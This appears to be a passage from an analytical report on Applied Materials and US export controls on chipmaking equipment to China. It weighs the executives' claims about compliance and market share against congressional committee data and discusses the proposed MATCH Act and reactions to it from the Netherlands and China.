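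At least two law firms have looked for shareholders who might sue. Scott+Scott's *Applied Materials Inc* says the firm is investigating whether directors and officers breached their duties to the company. Kessler Topaz's *Applied Materials, Inc.* advertises a securities fraud investigation and cites falls in the share price after news of the inquiries, including a 4% drop on 17 November 2023. Such firms often publish these notices after bad news about a listed company, and it is unclear whether either notice has led to a lawsuit.

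## What have the executives argued, and does the evidence support them?

Applied's executives have a fair point about foreign competition, since Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have sold far more than American ones to the Chinese companies that the US restricts. The executives' claims about compliance and market share are weaker, and they have said little in public about what they want the government to do.

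### What Dickerson and Hill have said

For most of 2025 the company talked about cost and uncertainty. In February it estimated what the December 2024 rule would cost it, and in August Dickerson warned that the China business had become harder to forecast.

Dickerson was more specific in Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) on 13 November 2025, saying that the company's growth had slowed because several rule changes over the previous year had shrunk the market it could serve in China, and because the mix of spending elsewhere was unfavourable. Dickerson added that Applied was "competing well and maintaining market share" where it could still operate. Hill estimated that the restrictions covered about 10% of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that in fiscal 2025.

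Hill's percentages include business that rivals would have won, so Applied's lost sales are smaller. The five largest toolmakers earned $38 billion in China in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and Applied earned about 27% of that. If the $38 billion is treated as the whole market, the restrictions closed off $3.8 billion of business in 2024, and Applied would have won about $1 billion of it at its 27% share.

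The executives said less about the controls in 2026. Dickerson's prepared remarks for Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), on 13 August, did not mention China or export rules. Hill now expected China revenue to rise in calendar 2026, led by factories making 28-nanometre chips. In November 2025, Dickerson had expected Chinese spending on equipment to fall, and in February 2026, Applied Materials' *Q1 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* had forecast roughly flat spending on older kinds of chip. Dickerson's latest statement, on 12 November 2026, which Wheatley quotes, was about demand from AI.

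### The claim to follow the rules

When news of the SMIC investigation broke in November 2023, Hill said Applied was committed to following the trade rules. All five toolmakers later told the House Select Committee on the CCP that they fully complied with export controls or had good enough procedures to do so. Four months after the committee published its report in October 2025, Applied admitted to the unlicensed SMIC shipments. At least ten of them took place in fiscal 2022, a year the committee's data covered.

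The committee summarised the five companies' assurances in one sentence, so Applied may have claimed only that its procedures were adequate. But its checklist for these shipments applied the wrong legal test, so even that claim was wrong for 2021 and 2022. The settlement is not evidence either way about the company's conduct since then.

### Customers that foreign rivals can still serve

The committee investigated for 11 months and obtained sales data from all five toolmakers. China's purchases from them rose 66% between 2022 and 2024, when they made up 39% of the toolmakers' worldwide revenue. The committee then looked at sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on the Entity List, on a list that bars US investment, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and their known affiliates. Sales to such companies can be legal, and the committee did not examine whether any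 of these sales broke the law.

| Toolmakers | 2024 sales to companies restricted at the time | Share of worldwide revenue | Change in sales since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied, Lam and KLA | $0.79 billion | 1.5% | down 56% |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | $4.21 billion | 9% | more than tripled |

Applied's share averaged about 2% over roughly the same period, or about half a billion dollars a year. Lam's was close to 4% and KLA's 1%. The committee agreed with the toolmakers that US controls had created an uneven market, in which foreign companies could sell billions of dollars of equipment to customers that American companies mostly could not supply.

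However, Applied could not have won most of that business. ASML accounted for $2.98 billion of the foreign total, and its main product is lithography machines, which Applied does not make. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied in etching and deposition, so its $1.23 billion is a better guide to what Applied might have lost, though that figure also includes some equipment Applied does not sell.

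The gap also shrinks when companies added to the lists later are included. Two of the three US toolmakers together earned only 2% of their 2024 revenue from companies restricted at the time, but 20% from companies restricted by February 2025. For ASML and Tokyo Electron, the figures were 9% and 19%. The American companies sold little to customers once the government had listed them, but sold heavily to others that it was about to list. At Lam, sales to listed companies fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while sales to companies that would soon be listed rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that some of these new customers were standing in for the listed ones.

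The committee concluded from this that controls on individual companies are too easy to get round. It wants the US to control sales to anywhere in China of every machine that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size in use. If allies refused to do the same, the US would apply its rules to their companies' machines too. Factories making 28-nanometre chips use wafers of that size, so the proposal would restrict sales to the customers Hill expects to lead Applied's growth in China. Applied would no longer lose sales to Tokyo Electron, but it would probably lose far more business than it does now.

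### Waiting for a decision

Dickerson's warning in August 2025 came during a real backlog of licence applications at BIS. The committee's older figures suggest that slow decisions were already a problem.

From January 2021 to late 2024, two toolmakers that the committee does not name filed 262 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 149 of them, refused 27 and returned 45 without acting on them. The other 41 were still pending when the committee reviewed the data. Some of those may have been recent, but they outnumbered the refusals.

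The same figures weaken the argument that the US shut its toolmakers out of SMIC. BIS approved more than half of the applications under the policy it adopted in 2020, which presumed refusal only for equipment "uniquely required" for 10-nanometre chips or finer. The committee thinks the approved machines were very likely for older kinds of chip.

### Is Applied losing ground in China?

Dickerson's claim about market share covers only the part of China where Applied can operate, which shrinks with each new restriction. The company could keep its share of that part while its share of all Chinese spending falls. Neither Dickerson nor Hill gave share figures in their prepared remarks. TrendForce, a market research firm, wrote after the November 2025 call that tighter controls were raising questions about the company's outlook.

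A rough comparison suggests that Applied did lose ground overall. Its China revenue grew 39% from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2024, against 66% for the five toolmakers together, so its share of their combined China sales fell from about 32% to 27%. The companies' fiscal years do not line up exactly, and much of the shift probably reflects purchases of lithography machines, which can lower Applied's share of total spending even if it loses no orders to competitors. China's share of ASML's immersion lithography systems, the kind that matters most to Chinese chipmakers, rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

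Chinese toolmakers are a more direct threat. They supplied 6% of their home market in 2020 and 14% in 2023, according to figures cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Their worldwide share rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. Most of their gains were outside lithography, in the kinds of machine that Applied sells.

Chinese toolmakers also have state backing. China's main chip investment fund has raised an estimated $100 billion over three rounds, and the latest round focuses on equipment. One state-owned toolmaker, SiCarrier, raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of one subsidiary. The Shenzhen government body that owns SiCarrier also owns chip factories, which gives SiCarrier ready customers. Applied may have better machines, but it cannot count on factories like these to keep buying them.

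The 2023 figures are too old to show whether Dickerson was right in November 2025. His claim is at least consistent with the forecast of rising sales and with Hill's remark in August 2026 that Applied has strong technology and market share in 28-nanometre production.

### What the company has asked for

A toolmaker that objects to uneven rules can ask Washington to loosen its own controls or to make allies tighten theirs. Looser US controls would bring back lost customers, while tighter allied controls would only stop Tokyo Electron from serving those customers.

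In their prepared remarks of November 2025 and August 2026, Dickerson and Hill asked for neither and only described what the rules had cost. Lobbying reports add little, because US law requires companies to disclose the issues they raised but not the positions they took.

Applied's federal lobbying spending rose from $830,000 in 2019 to $1.91 million in 2022, $2.41 million in 2024 and $3.34 million in 2025, according to Applied Materials (2026). Export rules are only one possible reason for the increase. The company also names corporate tax, research policy, the workforce and sustainability among its lobbying subjects, and it sought federal money for its research centre. Legis1, a site that tracks legislation and lobbying, lists the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act and the China Technology Transfer Control Act among the export-control bills in Congress, but it is unclear whether Applied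 lobbied on either.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a bill that addresses the complaint about foreign rivals. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would ban the sale and servicing of critical chipmaking machines for advanced factories in China. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and Senate on 2 April 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that supports the bill.

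Allies would have 150 days to bring their controls into line. If they did not, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to their machines built with American technology, as FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that also backs the bill, explains. That would cover many machines, because virtually every complex one contains a chip made with US technology, as the House committee points out. This extension would in effect end the exemption that Japan and the Netherlands received in December 2024.

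CNAS argues that allies face a coordination problem because controls work only if every supplier adopts them, and no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. Senator Andy Kim, a Democratic sponsor, said in a statement quoted by Manufacturing Dive that the bill "levels the competitive landscape". Some supporters overstate American companies' disadvantage. The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT* says that American toolmakers are restricted from selling to China while Dutch and Japanese ones face no matching restrictions. But American companies still sell billions of dollars of equipment there, and the Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China.

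The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. By then, industry lobbying had reportedly removed a countrywide ban on one type of etching machine and softened the limits on servicing. The White House had taken no public position when Freifeld reported on the bill in May, in *China criticizes US chip equipment bill in run-up to Beijing talks*. China had already prepared countermeasures, including a new decree. Supporters now plan to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. The text was still under negotiation on 25 November, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), which cites the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes.

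Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government calls the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. The government says each country should decide its own export controls. Members of the Dutch parliament have backed it, and some want protective measures at European level. China provides about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

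The limits on servicing could matter more than the limits on new machines. TrendForce expects Chinese factories to stockpile spare parts and turn to outside repair firms, but doubts that these firms could fully replace the original maker's software and precision components. Factories would keep their machines but get fewer working chips from them over time.

It is unclear whether Applied supports the bill. The company would gain if Tokyo Electron had to stop serving customers that Applied already cannot serve, but Chinese retaliation could hurt its remaining business. TrendForce also notes that the bill applies to whole companies, whereas earlier limits often applied to particular factories. That might cost Applied some sales to older plants owned by the same companies.

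### Research money and Chinese rivals

The best argument for Applied's side is that US-only export controls can leave China's factories just as well equipped. The sale goes to Tokyo Electron or a Chinese company, the profit funds a competitor's research, and the US has less to spend on staying ahead. The committee's figures support the first half of this argument, since foreign sales to restricted companies tripled while American sales fell by more than half.

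There is little sign that the controls have damaged Applied's research. Its research spending rose 10% in fiscal 2025, when Hill thought the restrictions were having their greatest effect, and according to Hill it has risen every year since Dickerson joined in 2012. It might have risen faster with more sales to China, but the company paid shareholders $6.3 billion in dividends and share buybacks in fiscal 2025, so a shortage of cash did not limit its research.

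The heads of other toolmakers have also played down the loss. The committee quotes Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, who said that if China could not expand, the factories "would be built somewhere else" after perhaps a "temporary hiccup". KLA's Rick Wallace made a similar point. The argument is stronger for ASML than for Applied, because customers outside China have no real alternative to ASML's best machines.

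The case for tighter controls is that by selling equipment to China's chip factories, foreign toolmakers help the Chinese toolmakers that intend to replace them. These companies need working factories to test and improve their machines. A factory that uses foreign equipment for most steps can try out Chinese machines one step at a time. The committee argues that a broad ban would remove this advantage, because China would have to replace every kind of machine at once, with fewer factories to learn in.

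ASML expects the opposite, that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmakers by leaving factories no other choice. The committee replies that Beijing already gives these companies about as much money as they can absorb. That only partly answers ASML, because a ban would also guarantee them customers, which subsidies alone cannot do. Their growth from 2020 to 2023 does not settle whether a ban would speed them up either. By 2015, well before the broad controls, China had already set out to replace foreign equipment, and the figures end about a year after those controls began.

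The committee goes too far in predicting that China's advanced chip production would "grind to a halt" without the five companies' annual sales. Chinese factories have bought tens of billions of dollars of machines since 2022, and those machines would keep running for years, though their performance would depend largely on whether anyone could still service them.
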